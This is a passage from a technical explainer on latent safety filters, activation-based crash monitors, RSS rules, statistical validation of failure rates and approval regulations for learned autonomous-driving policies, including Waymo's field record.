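$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\|\le q} V(z).$$

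In the braking example, suppose the pedestrian is 10 metres away. Holding speed for one step leaves 6.8 metres, so $V(z') = 1.47$ and the basic filter accepts the action. If recent predictions of the gap have been wrong by up to 1 metre, the lowest value within that range is 0.47, and the filter brakes.

This adaptive filter avoided the obstacle in the slippery-car example. Cao and Bansal also tested it on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, replaying recorded throws. When the camera images reached the world model late, the filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best of the earlier filters. The adaptive filter took 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 18 for the basic filter.

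They also prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, provided new drives resemble those used for calibration. The limit does not cover how often the car crashes, and they describe the method as reactive and without formal safety guarantees.

The observed error can rise too late on ice, because a car at constant speed moves as predicted until it brakes. If the brakes then deliver only 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 10.7 metres to stop, and a filter that starts braking at 9 metres is too late. The observed error also does not reveal a pedestrian whom the encoder has dropped, because the predicted and inferred latent states both lack the pedestrian and therefore agree.

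### What the encoder has dropped

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested two ways sensors can fail to give a filter necessary information. In the first test, a real robot arm had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax overheated. A filter with only a colour camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera never failed.

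In the second test, a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The colour camera could show a spill only after it had happened. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. A pedestrian who was behind the van before the car arrived presents the same problem, because the images would clearly show a collision but contain nothing that predicts it. Kim and colleagues reduced failures by using the extra sensors only in training and by making the filter intervene at lower predicted risk, and both changes made the robot more cautious.

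*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how cautious a given latent state forces a safety filter to be. Like the policy, a filter can distinguish two scenes only if the encoder has kept the difference between them.

Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. Suppose one cell contains 90 safe actions and 10 dangerous ones. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the 10 only by refusing the 90 as well. The *overlap* is the share of all safe actions that lie in such mixed cells. Mootz and colleagues prove that it is also the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter must refuse if it accepts no dangerous action in the data, because the filter must refuse every cell that contains a dangerous action.

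Their test was a simulated ball in a maze, with a block placed at random. The block appeared only in the camera images, while the ball's position and speed were also available as numbers. They compared three latent states for the filter, and used trained classifiers for the actual filtering because whole cells are too coarse. They set each classifier to accept about 2% of dangerous actions:

| Latent state that the filter uses | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Reachable goals reached |
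|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The planner's design, trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder's, trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all runs ended with it touching a wall or the block, versus 7% with the separate encoder.

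The fourth column is the most worrying for driving. All three filters met the 2% target on average, but the one using the planner's latent state accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. Most hazards in the maze came from walls, which can be avoided by knowing only the ball's position. A car's filter could likewise meet its target across all crashes and still miss many half-hidden pedestrians.

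Mootz and colleagues checked the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state could not distinguish the scenes in any pair, although the block was in the images. The filter with the separate encoder got 86% of the pairs right.

The world model in this test learned to predict its own latent states without reconstructing the images. A Dreamer-type agent, which does reconstruct them, might have kept the block. A team can check whether its own encoder keeps pedestrians by running the same test on pairs of scenes that differ only in a pedestrian. A separate encoder can recover information that the policy's encoder dropped, but only if the camera recorded it.

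### Crash warnings from a frozen policy

The Structured Representation Probe, or *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), is a simpler monitor that needs no world model or fallback policy. It uses a driving policy's internal activations to predict whether the car will collide, run a red light or stop sign, or leave its route within the next two seconds. It was trained on activations from three finished policies, DriveTransformer, UniAD and VAD, none of which learned by reinforcement learning.

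The policies store their activations as separate vectors for other road users (actors), the car itself (ego) and the map. SRP applies one linear probe to each type, which gives every vector a risk score $s_i$, and combines the $N$ scores into a single warning between 0 and 1:

$$r = \sigma\Big(\log \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N e^{s_i}\Big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The exponential lets one dangerous object raise the warning even when all the others score low. Suppose 19 vectors score −4 and one, for a pedestrian in the lane, scores 3. A plain average would be −3.65, which gives a warning of 0.03, while the formula above gives 0.51.

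Liang and colleagues tested SRP on 44 Bench2Drive routes that they had not used for training. On DriveTransformer, its *ROC-AUC* was 0.833. This is the probability that a random frame from the two seconds before a failure has a higher warning score than a random frame from elsewhere. The best of the three existing monitors, temporal consistency, reached 0.715. It measures how much the car's plans and controls have changed in recent steps. Computing SRP's score added 2.67% to the policy's running time.

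The advantage is smaller when the score is used to trigger an alarm. With the threshold set so that at most 5% of harmless frames raise an alarm, SRP warned of 49.7% of the failures on DriveTransformer, and temporal consistency warned of 50.5%. SRP's average lead time was 0.70 seconds with missed failures counted as zero, or 1.4 seconds for the failures it caught. A car at 8 metres per second needs 1.3 seconds to stop, so a typical warning leaves only about 0.1 seconds to spare.

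Those thresholds were also chosen on the test routes, which is impossible for a car on the road. When Liang and colleagues fixed the thresholds beforehand on other routes, temporal consistency caught 60.1% of the failures on DriveTransformer, while SRP caught 43.7% and raised slightly more false alarms. SRP still caught more failures than temporal consistency on the other two policies, with 76.5% against 55.7% on UniAD and 81.2% against 69.8% on VAD.

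### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

At 20 scored frames per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means one false-alarm frame per second on average. These frames will probably cluster, because neighbouring frames are similar, but they still add up to three minutes in every hour of driving, so a car that braked at every alarm would be unusable.

Alarms are even less informative when failures are rare. Suppose a car has one failure per hour. That hour contains 72,000 frames, of which 40 fall in the two seconds before the failure. SRP flagged 30% of such frames on DriveTransformer, which would be 12 frames here. It would also flag about 3,600 harmless frames, so only one flagged frame in 300 would be followed by a failure within two seconds. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures.

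### Whether the monitor needs the latent state

SRP's result does not show that a monitor needs access to the policy's internals. Its warnings on DriveTransformer relied heavily on the vectors for the car itself. A version with only those vectors had the same average lead time as the full version, and leaving them out reduced the share of failures caught from 49.7% to 31.0%.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, used recorded drives to test whether VAD's internal planning vector helps a monitor detect failed plans. They counted a plan as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the path the human driver took. A monitor trained on this vector reached an ROC-AUC of 0.868. A monitor trained only on the car's motion, the route command and the planned path reached 0.924, and adding the internal vector brought no statistically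 clear improvement.

This failure measure favours the second monitor because it is calculated from the planned path. But Advani and colleagues also found no clear benefit from adding the internal vector when they predicted other failures, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the road boundary.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In Liang and colleagues' main comparison, SRP had learned from labelled failures, while the existing monitors used fixed formulas. When Liang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the temporal-consistency features, ROC-AUC on DriveTransformer rose from 0.715 to 0.791. With thresholds chosen on the test routes, the classifier caught 52.8% of the failures, slightly more than SRP. Any team that proposes a latent monitor should therefore compare it with a monitor trained on the same labels using only the car's motion and plans.

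### Rules that ignore the latent state

Other monitors don't use the policy's activations. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes hazard monitors that compare the planned path with the predicted movement of nearby road users and hand control to a fallback controller if the two conflict. It also covers safety envelopes based on fixed rules, such as *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS).

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced RSS, starts from the fact that no car can rule out every crash. On a busy motorway, a car surrounded by others can't escape if one of them steers into it. RSS therefore turns the legal duty of care into mathematical rules. Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that compliance with these rules guarantees collision avoidance as a theorem. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous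 Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) states that this guarantee holds only if other road users also keep to certain principles.

In practice, RSS sets a minimum distance. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that a car beyond this distance may accelerate or brake as it likes, within its physical limits. If it gets closer, it must carry out a prescribed "proper response", such as braking. For a car following another, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the distance as

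$$d_{\min} = v\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+\rho a)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $\rho$ its response time, $a$ its maximum acceleration during that time, and $b$ the minimum braking it is sure to achieve afterwards. The vehicle in front has speed $v_f$ and might brake as hard as $b_f$.

If $v = 8$ metres per second, $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, and $a = 2$ and $b = 6$ metres per second squared, the distance for a stationary obstacle is $4 + 0.25 + 6.75 = 11$ metres, because the last term is zero. Under this rule, the car would therefore brake for the pedestrian in the lane about 2 metres earlier than with the latent filter in the example. Behind a car also moving at 8 metres per second that might brake at 8 metres per second squared, the distance falls to 7 metres.

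An engineer can check every term of this formula, but can't tell why a learned $V$ is 0.47. The rule also doesn't depend on the policy's encoder. If the encoder misses the pedestrian, a latent filter that uses the same encoder fails too, but a separate detector may still give the rule the pedestrian's position. Latent filters' main advantage is that they can learn to detect failures that are hard to define, such as spilling sweets. This matters less in driving, because most collisions are easy to define once the positions are known.

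However, the rule needs those positions, and a detector that reports only visible objects will miss a pedestrian hidden behind the van. Engineers could make the rule assume that someone may step out from behind any parked van, but the car would then slow down for every parked van. A latent state with memory could limit the caution to vans where the sensors had detected someone earlier, but so could a conventional tracker that stores where people were last seen.

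The car also has to act on a correct warning. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors on the planner SparseDriveV2 in two closed-loop encounters. In the first, animals crossed the road and RSS requested braking, but the software that chose between plans scored the planner's original plan higher and kept it. The car braked later and still hit the animals. In the second, RSS prevented a collision with a pedestrian in the lane. With a monitor based on the planner's own uncertainty instead, there was no sustained warning and the car hit the pedestrian.

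## Measuring failure rates and meeting approval rules

A proof covers only the inputs in its stated set, and a monitor can miss a pedestrian or warn too late. So before approving the car, someone has to run many test drives to estimate how often the complete system fails, monitors included.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the car fails in a share $p$ of all drives, and that the drives are independent. The probability of $n$ drives in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

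$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. A policy that drives 220 simulator routes without a failure, the number in Bench2Drive, could therefore still fail on 1.4% of such routes. At 150 metres per route, that is one failure every 11 kilometres of equally difficult driving.

The evidence about any single scenario is much weaker. Bench2Drive has only five routes per scenario, and five clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% (the $3/n$ shortcut is too rough for so few runs). Both bounds also assume that the routes are random draws from the kind of driving the claim is about. Bench2Drive's routes are a fixed list, and if a team has tuned its policy on that list, clean runs on it are no longer a fair sample of that kind of driving.

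To bound its rate of injury crashes at one per million miles, a car must drive about three million miles on the road without one. A car whose true rate is half that limit has only a 22% chance of passing this test, because it will average 1.5 injury crashes over that distance. A test that allows one injury crash needs 4.7 million miles for the same bound.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) gives the standard calculation of how far automated cars must drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

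That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate a similar death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and cause about 96 deaths, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury are enough for the injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't establish a car's fatality rate by test-driving it before release.

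### What retraining does to the evidence

All these figures apply to one fixed policy. Retraining may fix the targeted failure and cause another elsewhere, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free miles goes back to zero.

Suppose a fleet drives three million miles in a year without an injury crash, and the team retrains the policy every month. The year's record bounds the average rate of the twelve versions at one injury crash per million miles. The newest version has driven only 250,000 of those miles, which gives a bound of 12 per million. To count the older miles as evidence for it, the team has to assume that the update made nothing worse, which is what the test was supposed to show. If retraining also changes the encoder, the probes, the verified regions and the thresholds of a latent safety filter all describe the old encoder's latent state, which the policy no longer uses.

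Starting again is practical in simulation, and *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds it into the training loop. The method trains a policy on a set of scenarios and then tests it on newly sampled ones. If the policy fails in any of these, the method adds the failure to the training set, retrains the policy, and samples again. A test without failures establishes, with a chosen confidence, that the failure probability is below a chosen limit. For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the formula above gives a test size of 299 scenarios.

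Repeating such a test until the policy passes makes a false pass more likely. A policy that fails slightly more than 1% of the time has nearly a 5% chance of passing one test by luck. If a team tests 20 successive versions of that quality, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The team can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% among the 20 attempts, which raises the number of scenarios per attempt to about 600. Doubling the test adds little work in a simulator, but on the road it would mean driving six million clean miles instead of three million.

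Curcio and colleagues applied their method to balancing a pole on a cart and flying a small drone, both in simulation and on real hardware. Their guarantee covers only scenarios drawn from the distribution they chose. To use the method for city driving, someone would have to estimate, for example, how often pedestrians step out from behind vans, and errors in that estimate would make the guarantee less reliable.

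### Making rare events common

Most simulated drives past a parked van are uneventful. *Importance sampling* makes the dangerous ones more frequent and then corrects for having done so. With $p(x)$ for the probability of a scenario $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ for its probability in the test, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat p_{\text{crash}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[\text{crash}_i]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

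Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 1,000 passes and the car hits 5% of those who do. The true rate is then 5 crashes per 100,000 passes. Measuring it with 20% precision requires 96 crashes, which takes about 1.9 million passes in ordinary simulation. If the test makes the pedestrian step out in half of all passes, 96 crashes take only about 3,800 passes, 500 times fewer, and each crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The expected number of crashes in 4,000 such passes is 100, and $100 \times 0.002 / 4{,}000$ gives the correct rate of 5 per 100,000.

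The method depends on knowing which events cause crashes. If the car also crashes once in a pass where the pedestrian stays at the kerb, perhaps because it swerved around the van into oncoming traffic, that crash has a weight of 0.999 / 0.5 ≈ 2. It alone adds 50 per 100,000 to the estimate, ten times as much as all the other crashes together. More often, the 4,000 passes will contain no such crash, and the estimate will look precise but miss the larger risk. The weights also assume that a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 1,000 passes. If people step out three times as often, the true crash rate is three times the estimate.

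*Adaptive stress testing* searches for such unexpected crashes. A second learning algorithm controls the disturbances $x_t$ in the simulation, such as pedestrians' movements and sensor errors, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in a collision:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \sum_t \ln p(x_t) \quad \text{subject to a collision}.$$

A crash that needs one event of probability 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9, the natural log of that probability. One that also needs an equally rare sensor fault scores −13.8, so the search ranks the first crash higher. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely than those a tree search found, and it needed fewer simulator runs. The method needs no access to the policy's internals, so it works on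 a latent-space policy without changes. However, it produces examples of failure rather than a failure rate, and a search that finds no failures may have missed them.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used learned adversaries to obtain a valid estimate of the crash rate in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained the surrounding vehicles to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous move only at well-chosen moments. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this because almost every moment of driving is harmless, and the adversary learns nothing from harmless moments. The team therefore removed those moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, hence "dense" in the title. They then used importance weights to calculate the crash rate in normal traffic from the crashes the adversaries caused.

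They tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated vehicles. The evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with normal traffic. If the same factors held for fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles would fall to between 88,000 and 8.8 million. But the car received the simulated vehicles as data, not through its cameras. For a latent-space policy, such a test would skip the encoder, the part most likely to miss the half-hidden pedestrian. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the scarcity of dangerous events hinders training as well as testing.

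Near misses are another way to get more information per mile, since they happen more often than crashes. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN papers on vehicle rules, describes a European Commission study from October 2026 of a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an ROC-AUC of 0.883, and the time to collision reached 0.832. But a count of near misses predicts crashes only if the ratio between the two is known, and a ratio measured on human drivers may not hold for a learned policy. For example, a car that keeps long gaps but fails to detect one pedestrian in a thousand would have few near misses and a high crash rate.

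### When the test simulator is itself a learned model

A Dreamer-type agent's world model can serve as a fast simulator for counting failures. More runs in it reduce chance error in the estimated failure rate, but not the model's bias.

In the earlier case, pedestrians step out 10% of the time, but the world model generates this only 2% of the time. If the car hits half of those who step out, its real failure rate is 5%, but its rate in the model is 1%. A million imagined drives would give an estimate of 1%, plus or minus 0.02 percentage points, which is still only a fifth of the real rate.

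The error is likely to be worse for a policy that learned to exploit the same model during training, because the test is then most likely to miss failures in the situations the policy handles worst. A separate test model, trained on other data, avoids part of this problem. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the validation of world models among the field's open problems.

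Engineers can correct the bias with a smaller number of real or physically tested drives. They reproduce each drive in the model, calculate how much more often the car fails in reality, and add the difference to the model's estimate. In the example, 1,000 matched drives give a corrected estimate of 5% with a margin of about 1.2 points, assuming that every failure in the model is also a failure in reality. The same 1,000 drives would give a margin of 1.4 points without the model, so a poor model narrows the margin only slightly. If the model and reality disagreed on only one drive in 1,000, the margin would fall to 0.2 points. How much real testing a simulator can replace therefore depends on how well it agrees with reality, which engineers can measure only with real tests.

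Driving without failures in CARLA is likewise weak evidence of how well the encoder will handle images from a real camera in low sun. Curcio and colleagues note that policies trained purely in simulation often prove unsafe or unreliable on real machines, and their systems did not even use cameras.

### What approval asks for

Regulators have mostly responded to these difficulties by asking manufacturers for a *safety case*, a structured argument that the car is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. None of the main rules and standards requires the policy to be interpretable. The table summarizes them as of early December 2026.

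| Rule or standard | Status | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | objection period still running | no specific requirement |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26 | adopted, not binding by itself | no specific requirement |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | in force, amended | a description of how each input affects behaviour |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | passed, detailed rules still to come | no |
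| US federal rules | no safety rule specific to automated driving | no |
| California permits | required for testing and deployment | no |
| UL 4600 | voluntary standard | no |
| ISO 21448 | voluntary standard | no, but causes of unsafe behaviour must be sought |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | voluntary specification | possible support for the argument |

### The UN regulations

The UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems in June 2026. They share their technical content but differ in legal force (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, including the EU members, Japan and South Korea, and these countries recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries such as the United States, China and Canada each decide whether to adopt.

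UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. But the official notice (United Nations, 2026) opened a six-month objection period on 30 July for the binding one, Regulation 185, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of the member parties object.

Under both texts, the car must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, results from simulation, track and road tests, and a process for monitoring and reporting after release. It must also show that its virtual test tools are credible. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer must therefore propose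 and defend its own failure rate, and the authority must judge whether the evidence supports it. The UN is still working on guidance on what counts as sufficient evidence, which it may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

Two papers from October 2026, both summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, bear on learned policies. In the first, Japan raised three problems with *end-to-end* systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision: there is limited insight into their decisions, their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and the cause of an accident is difficult to find. Japan proposes to discuss whether such systems need their own requirements. This is the clearest sign that interpretability might one day become a condition of approval, but so far it is only a plan for a discussion.

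The second paper, from the Netherlands, proposes that authorities audit how a manufacturer manages its AI, including data, training, testing and changes to the model. One stated advantage is that updated models would not need re-approval, which would suit a team that retrains every month. An audit can establish that the team tests each new version properly, but the team still has to run those tests to measure the new version's failure rate.

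### European and British rules

The EU already has its own rules for cars without a driver. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers passenger or goods transport in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated parking. The Commission last amended it in March 2026, but the details below come from the original text.

The regulation suggests a target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure. By the $3/n$ rule, demonstrating this target by driving would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, the size Kalra and Paddock considered, would need 34 years of nonstop driving. Manufacturers must therefore base most of their case on scenarios, some of which the regulation specifies in detail.

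One of them is close to the junction example. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car that approaches the van at 8 metres per second, or 28.8 km/h, could meet this requirement and still hit the pedestrian at 8.8 km/h. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs just under 5 metres to slow down that much. Another clause calls for anticipatory behaviour around hidden pedestrians but gives no number. It would favour a policy that slows down beside the van.

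Approval cannot rest on simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness physical tests, and it chooses the combinations of speed, target and road shape, so a manufacturer can't train for a known list of tests. If the manufacturer uses simulation, it must show how well the results correlate with physical tests.

The regulation's documentation rules are the closest it comes to requiring interpretability. The manufacturer must list "all input and sensed variables" and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. For a conventional controller, this might be a table with a row for speed and a row for distance. The 2020 agent has 24,576 sensor values, too many to describe usefully one by one. An authority might accept a general description of what the camera and lidar contribute. If it wanted more detail, the interventions described earlier would be the natural way to provide it.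 The assessors must also find the manufacturer's argument for the safety concept "understandable and logical", but this requirement does not apply to the network itself.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires an authorised car to be able to drive itself safely and legally. The safety standard is again a careful and competent human driver. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN text to shape the technical requirements within a British system of authorisation, operator licences and supervision in use. The government still has to write the secondary legislation for much of this.

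### American practice

The United States has no federal approval procedure of this kind. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and press for recalls afterwards. *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (NHTSA, 2025) reports on a review of how 81 of these standards apply to new designs, including automated vehicles. The review, like certification and defect investigations, does not measure whether a policy brakes for pedestrians.

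The UN template could change that. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each signatory should start a process to adopt all or part of the text, or explain why it can't. Meanwhile, NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and is accepting comments until the end of July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' list of possible chapters includes the safety case, advanced testing methods and monitoring after deployment, but nothing on explaining a policy's decisions.

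California goes further than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission licenses passenger services. Under the deployment rules introduced in 2018, the manufacturer had to certify that it had tested the vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe for public roads. A revision the department proposed in 2025 would also require a safety case. The state can also restrict or suspend a permit quickly when something goes wrong, which gives it a form of control that doesn't depend on predicting the failure rate.

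### The technical standards

Manufacturers who have to write a safety case can turn to three documents.

*UL 4600* is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. It sets out what a safety case must address, including machine learning, the limits of the test data and the indicators to monitor once the product is in use, and it calls for an independent assessment. It doesn't prescribe a technology or a maximum failure rate. A team could offer probe results or interventions as evidence, and the assessor would ask what they add to the safety argument.

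*ISO 21448* covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, for instance when a working camera and a working network together miss a pedestrian. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour and try to reduce the set of dangerous situations, known and unknown. A decoded mask that repeatedly lacks half-hidden pedestrians would point to a triggering condition. The EU regulation requires its assessors to be competent in this standard's 2019 predecessor and in ISO 26262, which covers faults in electronics and software.

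*ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) extends both ISO standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers choosing training data, developing and testing the model, and monitoring it in use. It discusses explainability as one of several properties, including robustness, that can support a safety argument, so a manufacturer with strong test results can still make its case if its network is opaque.

Under current rules, a readable latent state cannot substitute for a low failure rate, so interpretability has a supporting role. It can help testers decide what to test and find the cause of a failure.

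### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the most evidence from driverless cars on real roads. Its record shows what field evidence can establish, but it can't be credited to latent-space reinforcement learning because Waymo's system isn't an example of that method.

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Chance can't explain a gap of that size, because human drivers would injure about 200 people over the same distance at the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. The record is much less informative about deaths. The national rate implies about three in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million death-free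 miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

The 82% also depends on the comparison group, because the human figures have to cover the same cities and types of road where Waymo's cars drive. Police records miss many human crashes (Kalra and Paddock cite estimates of 25% of injuries and 60% of all crashes), while a robotaxi's sensors record every one, so any correction relies on an estimate. The miles were also driven over several years of software changes, so the result applies to the newest version only if the updates didn't make the cars less safe.

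On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars kept driving on city streets, where they gave more than half a million rides a week.

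The injury statistics don't include this event because it injured nobody. The event also shows how the formula for clean miles can mislead, since the formula treats every mile as an independent trial even though all the cars in a fleet run the same software. Among several human drivers who meet a confusing closure, some will get it right, but if the policy handles it wrongly, every car in the fleet may drive into it. A million clean miles on other roads would not have revealed the fault.
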